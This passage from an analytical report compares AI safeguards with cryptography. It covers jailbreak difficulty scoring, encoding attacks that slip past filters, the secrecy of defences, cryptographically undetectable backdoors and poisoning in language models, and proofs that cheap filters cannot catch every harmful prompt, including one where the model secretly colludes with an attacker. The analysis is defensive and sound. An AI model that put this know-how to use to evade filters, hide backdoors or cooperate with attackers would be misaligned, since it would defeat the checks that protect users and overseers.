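bits of security. A filter that stops 99.9% of attempts has about 10 bits, and one that stops 99.9999% has about 20. Each further bit requires the developer to halve the error rate again, whereas the user of a cipher can lengthen a key by tossing a coin once more. AES-128 has about 126 bits.

### Why a safeguard cannot behave like a cipher

Changing one bit of a message block before encrypting it with AES changes about half of the 128 output bits. Cryptographers call this the avalanche effect, and it is not enough to make a cipher secure. A device would show the same effect if each output bit recorded whether its own randomly chosen half of the input bits contained an odd number of ones. Yet an attacker could learn the device's whole rule from 128 queries, each containing a single 1 in a different position.

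What cryptographers want is pseudorandomness. Let $F_k$ be a function with a secret key $k$ that answers each input with one bit. An attacker sends as many queries as an efficient program can and then guesses the answer to a new input $x$. The function is pseudorandom if every such attacker has

$$\Pr[\text{correct guess of } F_k(x)] \le \tfrac12 + \varepsilon$$

for a negligibly small $\varepsilon$. The queries then teach the attacker almost nothing about the next answer. Nobody has proved that AES achieves this, but its record under attack suggests that it does.

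A filter that passes or blocks messages can't be pseudorandom if it is any good:

1. A useful filter judges most requests correctly, including ones in wordings that its developers never saw.
2. Anyone who can recognise a harmful request can therefore predict most of the filter's answers.
3. Nobody can predict the answers of a pseudorandom function noticeably better than by tossing a coin.
4. Therefore a useful filter is not pseudorandom.

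Suppose that half of all requests are harmful and that a filter judges 99% of requests correctly. Someone who can tell which requests are harmful can then predict 99% of the filter's answers without querying it.

Developers could build a filter that scrambles its input as thoroughly as a cipher does. It might store fingerprints of a million known harmful requests and block any message with a matching fingerprint. Testing one message would reveal almost nothing about the rest of the list. But adding a comma to a listed request would change its fingerprint completely, so the filter would let the altered request through.

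Some safeguards already have a milder version of this problem, which Villa and colleagues call "mismatched generalization". Safety training mostly uses ordinary text in English and other common languages, but the model may also be able to interpret rarer languages and encodings such as Base64, which represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A harmful request in one of these forms may get past the safeguard. A filter has to detect harm in every form the model can interpret, and making the filter more like a cipher would cause it to miss harm in more of them.

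Learning also conflicts with keeping the training data secret. In a standard game, the attacker chooses all the training examples but one and offers two candidates for the last place. A referee adds one of them at random and trains the model. The attacker then inspects the model and guesses which candidate the referee added. Villa and colleagues argue that a classifier secure in this game couldn't tell cats from dogs.

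This conclusion is right if security has to be perfect. Replacing examples one at a time can turn any training set into any other, so if no replacement affects the model, the model hasn't learnt from its data. But with 10,000 examples, each replacement can have a barely detectable effect, and together these effects can still produce a useful classifier. The conflict is therefore less severe for large training sets than the conclusion suggests.

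### Could a safeguard still be hard to attack?

The argument about pseudorandomness shows that people can predict most of a filter's answers, but an attacker is looking for one of its mistakes. In principle, those mistakes could be scattered so irregularly that an attacker could find one only by guessing. Opacity could offer no more protection than that, and a filter that stops 99.9% of attempts would still have only about 10 bits of security, which means an attacker would need about 1,000 guesses on average. A better defence would need a filter that makes fewer mistakes or a tighter limit on guesses.

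Smoothness, meaning that similar inputs get similar answers, can help the defender and does not automatically make an attack easy. Suppose a filter blocks every message that scores above 0.5, gives a harmful message 0.9, and never changes its score by more than 0.05 when one word changes. An attacker then has to change at least eight words, by which point the message may no longer ask for anything harmful.

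Attacks on image classifiers took little effort because misclassified pictures lay very close to ordinary ones and attackers could use the classifiers' outputs to find them. The effort needed to beat a text filter likewise depends on its mistakes and the feedback it gives attackers, not on smoothness alone.

A designer might also combine a learned part with a keyed one. Suppose a provider trains 100 filters and uses a secret key to assign each message to one of them, so that adding a comma usually sends the message to a different filter. Nobody without the key can predict which filter will read a message. But if a message fools 20 of the 100 filters, about one in five of its slightly altered versions will get through. The protection is limited by the message that fools the largest share of filters:

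$$\max_x\ \Pr_k[\,f_k \text{ wrongly passes } x\,]$$

For AES-128, the corresponding probability is the chance of guessing the key, $2^{-128}$. The probability is probably far higher for learned filters, because networks trained on similar data often make the same mistakes.

The provider could instead block a message if any of the 100 filters flagged it. If each filter independently and wrongly flagged 0.05% of ordinary messages, the system would block nearly 5% of them.

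Cryptographic keys work better on questions with exact answers, such as whether a piece of text came from the user. Software can attach a cryptographic tag to the user's text, and an attacker who controls a web page can't forge that tag. An AI agent could then reliably identify which instructions to trust. It would still have to ignore instructions without a tag, though, and if it learns to do this only through training, that part of the defence is as hard to analyse as before.

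### Where the AI provider has the advantage

Schneier points out in the 2020 essay that an eavesdropper can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them later. A cipher must therefore resist any attack invented while its messages still matter. An AI safeguard only has to work when a request arrives, because a jailbreak discovered next year can't retrieve an answer that the model refused to write this year.

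Providers can also repair a safeguard quickly. Anthropic had a new classifier running less than three weeks after the government's order on Fable 5, whereas replacing a widely used cipher usually takes years. But a repair may stop only the reported technique, and a provider can't repair copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

An attacker who has a piece of text and its encrypted version can test keys on their own computers without anyone noticing. Testing a hosted safeguard usually means sending queries to the provider, who can log them and ban the account. The provider has less of an advantage when the attacker can develop most of the attack on a similar model.

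Partial success may also be worth less against a safeguard. Merely telling two encrypted messages apart counts as breaking a cipher, whereas someone who wants a model's help with a dangerous ten-step procedure needs every step to be right. If the model's answers are each right 90% of the time, all ten are right about 35% of the time. If a jailbreak lowers the model's accuracy to 60%, that falls to 0.6%:

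$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35, \qquad 0.6^{10} \approx 0.006$$

This assumes that the attacker can't check the steps and ask again. It also doesn't apply when a single mistake does all the damage, as when an AI agent emails a password to a thief.

### Safes and smart cards

UL, a US testing company, rates burglary-resistant safes by how many minutes they withstand attack, and doesn't claim that a burglar will never get in. The classes in UL (2009) run from TL-15, for a safe whose door resists tools, to TXTL-60X6, for one whose door and body resist tools, torches and explosives. According to Security Safe Store's *Burglary Rating Classification*, testers succeed against a TL-15 safe if they open the door or cut a hole of six square inches through it. Another retailer, Dean Safe, says the clock runs only while a tool is working on the safe, so it stops while testers replace a broken drill bit.

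The testers are experts working in ideal conditions. *How Safe Is Your Safe?*, an article in the jewellery trade magazine JCK, reports that a typical burglar might take three or four times as long. The rating is therefore a minimum, which an owner can compare with the time a guard needs to respond to an alarm. The computer scientist Matt Blaze surveyed such measures in a paper on safecracking and thinks people working in computer security can learn much from them.

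The hours AISI's experts need to find a jailbreak are a similar measure, and a provider that monitors its users has something like a guard. But a burglar who drills through one safe must start again on the next, while someone who finds a universal jailbreak can reuse it in minutes.

The European rules for smart cards, the chips in bank cards and similar devices, score the effort of finding an attack and, separately, the effort of repeating it on another card. Under ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), evaluators add up these points for the easiest attack they can identify. A total of 15 or less earns no rating, 16 to 20 counts as basic resistance, and 31 or more counts as high.

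The table shows these points for two invented attacks. In the first, an expert takes three weeks to extract a secret from a chip, and a less skilled person repeats the attack in an afternoon. In the second, an expert finds a universal jailbreak in an afternoon, and an amateur copies it in minutes. Both attacks score zero on a further factor, access to special test samples.

| Factor | Chip: finding | Chip: repeating | Jailbreak: finding | Jailbreak: repeating |
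|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Expertise | 5 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Knowledge of the design | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Number of devices needed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 11 | 9 | 7 | 2 |

The chip scores 20 and receives a basic rating, while the safeguard scores 9 and receives none. Even if finding the jailbreak took a team of experts in several fields more than a month, the safeguard would score 15, one point short of a basic rating. ENISA designed the scale for smart cards, so these scores are not an official assessment of AI. They do show that making an attack hard to find adds little protection if anyone can easily reuse it. ENISA assumes that whoever finds an attack shares complete instructions, but acknowledges that rival criminals may not.

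Whether an attack is practical can depend on how quickly the defender responds. ENISA describes a card that contains only its own keys, in a system that deactivates them within days of the owner reporting the card lost. If extracting the keys takes a week, the attack is "not practical", and the card counts as highly resistant to it. But if the card contains a key that the whole system shares, an attack may be worthwhile even if it takes a year. A universal jailbreak is more like the shared key, because it works from any account until the provider repairs the safeguard. The provider also has to discover the jailbreak, whereas a card's owner will usually notice that the card is missing.

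ENISA's scale also gives points for secrecy. If an attack requires "critical" knowledge of a chip's design, that alone adds 11 points, over a third of the total needed for a high rating.

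## Does keeping the design secret help?

Kerckhoffs's principle is narrower than the rule many people remember, which is that secrecy is worthless. ENISA's points for secrecy may therefore not contradict it.

### What Kerckhoffs and Shannon wrote

Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, listed six requirements for a military telegraph cipher in an 1883 article (Guillot, *Auguste Kerckhoffs et la cryptographie militaire*). The second, in an English translation that Gantmann and Akhawe quote in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, is that the system must "not demand secrecy" and may "without inconvenience fall into enemy hands". Kerckhoffs adds, in a closing passage that Guillot quotes, that the more secrecy a military cipher requires, the less it is worth.

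Both statements are about ciphers that depend on a secret design, and neither recommends giving a design to the enemy. If a system would still be secure after its design leaked, keeping the design secret may slow an attacker down. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* accepts this, but warns that relying on secrecy is risky and that hiding designs has, over decades, tended to weaken them indirectly.

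Part of the third requirement is that users must be able to change the key at will, which Gantmann and Akhawe think people often forget. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, combines the two requirements into a general rule that a system should have as few secrets as possible and that they should be easy to replace. An army whose key leaks can choose another the same evening, but if the design leaks, the army needs a new cipher and has to retrain everyone who uses it.

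Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, put the principle more bluntly in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), which assumes that the enemy "knows the system being used". He calls this assumption pessimistic and therefore safe, but realistic in the long run, because the enemy will probably find out eventually.

Shannon also explains how to treat a secret design mathematically, by counting the choice of design as part of the key. If the enemy knows only that the sender uses one of $N$ equally likely ciphers with keys of the same length, trying them all takes $N$ times as long. The secret therefore adds at most

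$$\log_2 N$$

bits of security. Three possible ciphers add about 1.6 bits, and a thousand add about 10, which the sender could also get by making the key ten bits longer. This calculation assumes that the enemy can list the possible designs. An enemy who can't must discover the design in some other way, such as by taking a device apart.

### A secret cipher in a billion cards

The MIFARE Classic is a contactless card that transport systems such as London's Oyster used for tickets and many offices used for door locks. Its maker, NXP, protected it with a secret cipher called Crypto-1. Nohl, Evans and colleagues report in *Reverse-Engineering a Cryptographic RFID Tag* that the design stayed secret for 14 years, while NXP and its predecessor shipped more than a billion units.

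Crypto-1 has a 48-bit key. In 1998 a digital-rights group built a machine that could try every key of a cipher with 56-bit keys, which has 256 times as many. But nobody can try keys on a cipher without knowing how to run it, so keeping Crypto-1's design secret protected it from this kind of search, as a longer key would have.

Nohl and two collaborators dissolved the plastic card, polished away the chip's layers one at a time and photographed them through an ordinary microscope. They used software to help identify the logic gates, then traced the connections between those that made up the cipher. According to *Mifare Cipher Exposed* (2008), they announced their results at a hacker conference on 28 December 2007. With the design known, 64 programmable chips could try all $2^{48}$ keys in under 50 minutes. Nohl (2008) puts the price of that hardware at $100,000 and lists a cleverer attack that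 takes 30 seconds on an ordinary PC.

A second group worked out the cipher without opening a chip. Garcia, de Koning Gans and colleagues (2008), in *Dismantling MIFARE Classic*, used a device costing about €40 to exchange messages with card readers, and deduced the cipher from the replies, with some help from the earlier group's talk and an online description of a similar NXP cipher. After one or two exchanges with a genuine reader, they could recover its secret key in less than a second. Radboud University Nijmegen's *Security Flaw in Mifare Classic* dates the discovery to 7 March 2008. NXP asked a court to stop publication, but the judge ruled against the company on 18 July.

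Secrecy held off public attacks for 14 years, although a criminal who broke the cipher would probably have kept quiet. But according to NXP, about 200 million of the cards were in use when the secret came out, and because the cipher was part of the hardware, changing it meant replacing cards. Some building access systems also used the same key for every card, which made the key hard to replace too. Transport operators still had central computers that looked for signs of cloned cards, which did not depend on the cipher.

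Earlier outside review could have led to a better cipher. Nohl and colleagues estimate that a cipher with a 64-bit key and better random numbers could have fit in the same area of the chip. The search that took 50 minutes would then have taken about six years, though stopping the cleverer attacks would have required further fixes.

### The case for disclosure

The most familiar argument for disclosure is that it helps people find flaws early. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* cites the programmers' saying that with enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow. It also includes Schneier's caveat that open code is safer only if people actually study it and developers fix the flaws that are found.

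Publishing attacks can also change practice where warnings have failed. Experts had long doubted that anonymised databases were really anonymous, but organisations began to take the risk seriously only after researchers identified people in published data, including Netflix viewing histories. Kerckhoffs had made a similar case for publishing attacks when he showed how to break the ciphers of his day and denied that this made him "a bad citizen".

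Disclosure also makes threat models more accurate. A provider might state that it has tested its classifier only on English text. A customer with Polish users would then know to add another safeguard, and outsiders could check whether the claim is true. An attacker could also learn from the statement that Polish is worth trying, but an attacker can find that out with a few queries, whereas a customer may never think to check.

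The last argument is about public trust. Most people can't judge an encryption system or an AI model for themselves, and they often can't avoid one that their employer or government has chosen. They rely on regulators, certificates and published tests, all of which require somebody outside the company to know how the system works.

These arguments apply to opaque mechanisms, but publishing weights helps reviewers less than publishing a cipher does. A cryptographer can use the design of AES to calculate a limit on how effective some attacks can be, but nobody can do that with a classifier's weights. The weights mainly give outsiders gradients, which are as useful to a criminal as to an honest tester. A description of how the parts fit together is more informative for its length. It could reveal, for example, that a classifier checks answers without the requests that prompted them, or that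 its developers trained it only on a fixed list of attacks.

*The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* also argues that full disclosure can make a system less useful even if nobody breaks in, because people start to game the measure it uses for its decisions once they know what it is. In the paper's view, this difficulty has no good parallel in computer security.

### What secrecy can buy

Keeping a design secret can make attacks fail more often, as it did with MELON, the defence that runs a model twice. Secrecy can also give the defender time. Under coordinated disclosure, now common in computer security, a researcher reports a flaw privately and publishes it only after the developer has had a chance to repair it.

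That time is valuable only if the defender uses it. Nohl argues that obscurity adds security only in the short run, and that the lack of outside review does harm later. A short delay is worth more to an AI provider that can replace a classifier within weeks than it was to NXP, whose cards were already in use. A provider that relies on the delay instead of replacing its classifier loses this advantage.

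### How much is one small secret worth?

Fenaux and colleagues tested attacks that use a substitute network. These worked best when the substitute matched the target, with both defended or both undefended, so a defender might gain by hiding whether its model is defended. To estimate the gain, they treated the choice of model as a game in which the attacker tries to maximise the number of mislabelled photographs and the defender tries to minimise it.

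The table gives the results for one of their nine attacks on ImageNet. Each figure is the average share of photographs that the target mislabels, including those it would mislabel without the attack.

| Attacker's substitute | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the defender announces its choice, the attacker picks the matching substitute. The defender then does best with a defended model, which mislabels 36.41% of the photographs. Suppose instead that the defender secretly uses an undefended model with probability $q$. The expected share of mislabelled photographs is

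$$58.16\,q + 30.01\,(1-q)$$

if the attacker uses an undefended substitute, and

$$34.84\,q + 36.41\,(1-q)$$

if the attacker uses a defended one. At $q \approx 0.215$ both equal 36.07%, so the attacker can't gain by choosing either. The secret has saved the defender 0.34 percentage points.

Secrecy helped in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset, by between 0.02 and 1.04 points. When the attacker could choose the most effective attack, as a real attacker would, secrecy gave no benefit on CIFAR-10 and only 0.18 points on ImageNet, or nine of the 5,000 photographs in the test. Defending the model mattered far more than keeping the defence secret. The most effective attack made undefended ImageNet models mislabel 71.09% of photographs, but no attack in the game made defended ones mislabel more than 36.41%.

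Fenaux and colleagues' result is rather weak evidence for their view that transparency and security can conflict more generally, because the study covers only image classifiers and attackers who send no test queries. On CIFAR-10, pictures made with the same attack on an undefended substitute fooled undefended models 85.55% of the time and defended ones 15.68% of the time. An attacker who could send ten such pictures would therefore usually discover whether the model was defended, unless the defender kept switching models.

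The game also requires the open defender to commit publicly to a single model, so openness can never do better than secrecy. A defender could instead publish the whole policy, including the 21.5% probability, and hide only which model each random draw selects. The attacker would still get 36.07% with either substitute, so all of the benefit comes from hiding the draw. The draw therefore acts as the key in Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a cipher should remain secure when everything except the key is public.

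### Which secrets work like a key?

A good key is hard to guess and easy to replace, and replacing it makes whatever the attacker learnt about the old one useless. Few of the things an AI provider might hide have all three properties.

A model's weights are hard to guess, but they make a poor cryptographic key because they are too expensive to replace. Hiding them is still sensible because it prevents attackers from computing exact gradients, although attackers can often use a substitute model instead.

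A provider can change a filter's threshold in seconds, but an attacker can find the boundary between passed and blocked messages without knowing the threshold's value. A small change also leaves many old attacks working. If a filter blocks messages that score above 0.5 and a jailbreak scores 0.1, lowering the threshold to 0.4 does not block it.

Training data can't be replaced in the same way, because a provider can't make people forget what has leaked. A provider may still have good reasons to hide it, such as protecting the privacy of people whose details it contains. But even limited access to a model can expose some of its training data, as *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* points out, so a provider shouldn't count on keeping it secret.

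Whether a defence exists is a yes-or-no question, so on Shannon's calculation hiding the answer adds at most one bit to an attacker's uncertainty. A chatbot usually reveals that it has a defence the first time it refuses a request.

Test results are different because the safeguard doesn't use them. A provider can immediately publish the overall success rate, the hours testers spent and the access they had, because these are very useful to customers and reveal little to attackers. The exact wording of a successful jailbreak is dangerous, but the provider can usually publish it after fixing the weakness. If the provider withholds everything, customers can't tell whether it is doing so to protect them or to protect its reputation.

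The best secrets to rely on are ordinary cryptographic keys, such as one that authenticates a user's instructions, and fresh random choices. Random choices help only if the options fail on different inputs.

### Showing the design to selected testers

An AI provider could share its weights, thresholds and training methods with selected testers without making them public. It could then publish what the testers found and delay any details that would help an attacker. Companies often make a similar arrangement with outside security auditors, and many commit in advance to publishing the auditors' report.

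Such testers can also measure how much a safeguard depends on secrecy. One team attacks it with only public access, and an equally skilled team attacks it with full knowledge of the design. If the first team succeeds 5% of the time and the second 90%, a leak would badly weaken the safeguard, and the provider should strengthen it before that happens. If the rates are 5% and 8%, the provider loses little by publishing the design.

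Developers can also publish the components and keep the complete system private. NIST requires a full public description of every cipher in its competitions, and companies then use the winners in products whose overall design they don't disclose. Outsiders can examine the part that most needs expert review, while an attacker still has to work out how the product uses it.

Selected testers can't fully replace open scrutiny. A company may choose testers who are friendly or who all use similar methods, and nobody else can check their conclusions without the same access. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* notes that the terms of service of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage the research needed to find vulnerabilities. Researchers the company hasn't selected may then risk legal trouble for reporting a flaw, while criminals can ignore the terms.

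## Can difficulty of analysis be turned into a proof of security?

Even well-chosen testers can report only on the attacks they tried. A reduction like Rabin's, which shows that decrypting without the key is as hard as finding prime factors, would also cover attacks nobody has invented yet.

For an AI safeguard, such a proof would turn any successful attack into a solution to a hard problem. It could also put a minimum price on attacks. If the conversion has to run the attack $q$ times and does little other work, then

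$$T_{\text{attack}} \ge \frac{T_{\text{problem}}}{q}$$

where each $T$ is a number of computing steps. With a problem that takes $2^{128}$ steps and a conversion that runs the attack $2^{20}$ times (about a million), every attack takes at least $2^{108}$ steps. The estimate for the problem itself still rests on years of failed attempts to solve it, as trust in AES does.

A proof also needs an exact definition of a successful attack, which general-purpose AI systems lack. Villa and colleagues give the example of an assistant that, when asked about the user's next meeting, says it is the one after the current meeting, which is correct but useless. Most of the theory therefore deals with simpler cases, such as a classifier whose input an attacker may change only slightly.

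### Classifiers protected by signatures

A digital signature is a short string that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, but that anyone can check with the matching public key. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical task in which every input, such as a picture, comes with a signature. The classifier rejects inputs with invalid signatures and passes the rest to an ordinary network.

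An attacker who alters the picture also needs a valid signature for the altered version. Suppose the ordinary network mislabels 5% of untouched pictures and an attacker could fool it on all the rest. With the signature check, the attacker succeeds only about 5% of the time unless they can forge signatures. The proof covers every efficient attacker, meaning one whose computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

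An attacker with unlimited computing power could try every possible signature until one worked. The bad inputs therefore still exist, but no efficient program can find them. Designers of opaque defences have often hoped for this effect, and here it is proved. The proof does not depend on the network inside the classifier, so any other network would be just as well protected.

The task is artificial, however. The light that reaches a camera from a stop sign carries no signature. Signatures don't help a chatbot either, because the attacker writes the whole message and could give it a valid signature. Garg and colleagues leave open whether computational hardness can protect natural tasks such as image classification.

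They also prove a converse. If a classifier resists efficient attackers but not unlimited ones, and its inputs are easy to generate, then it must contain a hard problem of the general kind cryptographers look for. A designer who claims that a safeguard's bad inputs exist but are infeasible to find is therefore claiming to have found such a problem, though few designers of opaque safeguards can say what the problem is.

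For some tasks, no such problem can help. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, studied inputs made of $n$ parts that vary independently. If a classifier gets even a small constant fraction of such inputs wrong, an efficient attacker can make it misclassify nearly any input by changing only on the order of $\sqrt{n}$ parts. The attacker needs only query access to the classifier, the correct labels and a supply of typical inputs.

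This result doesn't settle what happens with images, because the parts of a real photograph don't vary independently and neighbouring pixels tend to match. It also doesn't contradict the signature proof, because a signature depends on the picture it signs.

### Backdoors that a buyer cannot find

Hardness can also protect an attacker from the defender. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company plants a backdoor, a hidden rule that lets anyone with a secret key change the classifier's answer by slightly altering the input. The company could then sell applicants a service that adjusts the last few digits of the amount they request so that the bank approves the loan.

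One version of the backdoor works with any classifier and relies on digital signatures. Inputs that trigger it contain a valid signature, which nobody can produce without the key. A buyer who only sends queries can't find any input on which the classifier behaves differently from an honest one. Seeing other people's triggers doesn't help the buyer make new ones. Further training may not remove the backdoor either, because the seller can rebuild any network so that standard training leaves its weights unchanged.

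This is a black-box result, meaning it assumes the buyer can't look inside the classifier. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), anyone who inspects the weights can easily find the signature check. A buyer who found it still couldn't work out the key but would know not to use the classifier.

The white-box result is stronger because the buyer gets all the weights and training data and still can't tell whether there is a backdoor. The seller can follow the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers it uses. But Goldwasser and colleagues proved this only for two kinds of network with a single hidden layer and random first-layer weights. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the proof compares the weights with a known random distribution, and nobody knows such a distribution for the weights of a typical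 pre-trained model.

The white-box backdoor also has weaknesses for its owner. The key is a fixed change to the input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to recover the key and use the backdoor. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that, for one of the two kinds of network, an attacker without the key can efficiently outperform the owner, which leaves the key with little value.

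Bogdanov and colleagues describe a backdoor for deep networks that avoids this problem. It lets its owner find very different inputs that the network treats as nearly identical, which nobody else can do efficiently if certain lattice problems are hard. (These problems also underlie much of post-quantum cryptography.) If a buyer is equally likely to receive a clean or a backdoored network, even a test with unlimited computing power identifies which it is with probability at most

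$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}$$

where $\varepsilon$ shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{m/n}$ if the first layer turns $n$ numbers into $m$. The first layer must be random and stay fixed during training, the later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers. Language models are not normally built this way.

| Backdoor | Networks covered | What the buyer can examine | Tests that fail |
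|---|---|---|---|
| Signature-based, Goldwasser and colleagues | Any classifier | Answers to queries | All efficient tests |
| Random-number-based, Goldwasser and colleagues | Two kinds with one hidden layer | Weights and training data | All efficient tests |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | All weights | All tests, apart from a small advantage |

In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built one of the 2022 backdoors with free, widely used numerical software, so a seller doesn't need unusual tools for the white-box attack. They detected no difference between clean and backdoored networks in either weights or behaviour. The theory predicts this result, but it adds little support for the claim that no efficient test exists, since very weak ciphers have also passed statistical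 tests. The evidence for that claim is the reduction, which the team did not try to reproduce.

### What the supplier controls

An outsider who can only slip examples into the training data is much weaker. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who plant a trigger rule only through the labels of training examples. If training can teach the rule to the model, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. A rule that nobody can learn efficiently from examples therefore can't be planted this way.

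Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the text, the defender's reconstruction became more successful as the attack did. When the secret made the rule hard to learn, both did no better than chance. The defender needs the model's weights and enough examples of inputs that do and don't trigger the backdoor, and these examples may be hard to collect if triggers are rare. Even so, the result removes the most serious concern about this kind of attack, that the trigger rule might be impossible to reconstruct in principle.

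A company that buys a finished safeguard faces the more serious threat, because the supplier controls the weights and the random numbers. Suppose it buys a filter for harmful requests and the supplier secretly sells a way past it. The filter could pass every test the buyer runs, and for some kinds of network, even access to the weights wouldn't help the buyer find the way past. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that someone could replace a perfectly robust classifier with one that has an adversarial example close to every ordinary input, and no efficient test would reveal the switch.

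The buyer can reduce the risk by supplying the random numbers used in training and requiring a cryptographic proof that the supplier ran the agreed program on the agreed data. Producing such a proof takes considerably more computing than the training alone. This approach also works only if the buyer knows which program to ask for, and many buyers hire a supplier because they lack that knowledge.

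### Can a cheap filter guard a more powerful model?

Even an honest supplier may be unable to build the filter a buyer wants. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models, no filter much faster than the model itself can detect every harmful prompt. The theorem depends on several assumptions:

1. Time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that one person can create quickly but that take anyone else a set amount of time to solve, however many computers they use.
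2. The filter has much less computing time than the model.
3. The filter's developers can query the model, but the filter can't use the model's weights or internal activations when it checks a prompt.
4. Harmless prompts vary widely, and the filter must let nearly all of them through.

The model can then extract information from a prompt that the filter doesn't have time to extract. Ball and colleagues show that some harmful prompts can be impossible for the filter to distinguish from harmless ones, even though the model responds differently to the two kinds.

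Cryptographers have good reason to believe the first assumption. In 1996, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed a time-lock puzzle using a calculation that seems impossible to speed up by sharing it among computers. A large quantum computer would break that puzzle, but newer ones are based on lattice problems. The second assumption fits commercial practice, since companies want filters that add little to their costs.

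However, the theorem establishes only that such models exist. Ball and colleagues designed the model for the proof, and they acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived. The proof doesn't establish whether any particular commercial model has such prompts, how often an ordinary attacker would succeed, or how many queries that attacker would need. A filter could miss some prompts and still stop nearly every attacker.

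Ball and colleagues answer that contrived weaknesses have become real ones before. In 2016 a thief took more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum network by exploiting a flaw that had once seemed purely theoretical.

One response is to give the filter as much computing time as the model, so that the theorem no longer applies. The filter would then need about as much computing as the model it guards, and Ball and colleagues ask why anyone who trusted such a filter wouldn't use it instead of the model. A bank might still use both, just as it requires a second signature on large transfers. But Ball and colleagues also prove that if the model secretly cooperates with the attacker using a shared secret key, no efficient filter can detect the harmful prompts, even one with more computing time than the model.

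*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) studies more generally how much computing attackers and defenders need. It proves that for every classification task a program can learn efficiently enough, there is an attack using about $S$ steps that fools every defender limited to well under $\sqrt{S}$ steps, a defence using about $S$ steps that withstands every attacker with a similarly small limit, or both. If $S$ is a trillion, $\sqrt{S}$ is a million. But the guarantees can be weak. In one setting, the attack makes these limited defenders wrong only 10% of the time, while the defence may be wrong on up to 25% of an attacker's questions.

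They also prove that, for some specially designed tasks with many valid answers, a defender who does extra computing after seeing the question can beat every fixed model trained on the same budget. This gives some theoretical support to systems that use a check requiring little compute for most requests and one requiring more for suspicious ones.

Another response is to screen the model's outputs. An output filter can block an answer that anyone would recognise as harmful, such as plain instructions for making a nerve agent, even when the prompt looked innocent. Ball and colleagues therefore consider answers whose harm is hard to judge, such as a business plan that saves money by quietly excluding certain customers. They prove that for some models and standards of harm, no efficient output filter can separate harmful answers from harmless ones. Both the model and the standard of harm in that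 proof are artificial, so it is a weak objection to screening for recognisable weapons instructions.

A probe avoids the theorem in a different way, because it reads the activations of the model it protects. If the model has spent time uncovering a hidden request, the result may be visible in those activations, so the probe doesn't need to repeat the work. This doesn't prove that probes are secure, but it is a good reason not to rely only on filters outside the model. Ball and colleagues draw the same conclusion about external filters.

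### A proof that works for opaque networks

Randomised smoothing provides a guarantee for a classifier without requiring anyone to understand its network. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved the standard version in 2019. The defender adds random noise to a picture, labels it with the network, repeats this many times with fresh noise, and takes the most common label.

The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ for each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let $p_A$ be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and $p_B$ the probability that it gets the runner-up. The final label then can't change if the attacker's alteration is smaller than

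$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so 0.99 becomes 2.33 and 0.01 becomes −2.33. For $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$,

$$R = 0.25 \times (2.33 + 2.33) \approx 1.16$$

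The proof relies on the noise, whose distribution the defender knows exactly. Altering the picture moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, but if it moves only a short distance, the old and new clouds largely overlap. No network can then give very different proportions of labels to the two clouds. In the worst case, an alteration of size $r$ lowers $p_A$ to

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

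In the example, an alteration of size 0.5 leaves at least 91% of the noisy copies with the original label. The share can't fall to half until the alteration reaches 1.16.

This applies to any network, including one from a dishonest supplier. Goldwasser and colleagues use a related method, which averages numerical scores instead of counting labels, to disable backdoors without detecting them. It works if the trigger is much smaller than the noise. A supplier who knows $\sigma$ can design a larger trigger, and a buyer who responds by adding more noise makes the classifier less accurate.

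The guarantee is also smaller than it may sound. Changing all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 picture by the usual limit of 8/255 gives an alteration of size

$$\frac{8}{255}\times\sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74$$

which is beyond the guaranteed 1.16. To cover it with the same probabilities, the defender would need $\sigma$ of about 0.75, and noise that strong would hide much of the picture. Garg and colleagues note that alterations larger than the guaranteed size can still fool classifiers while looking the same to people. The guarantee also protects wrong labels as firmly as right ones.

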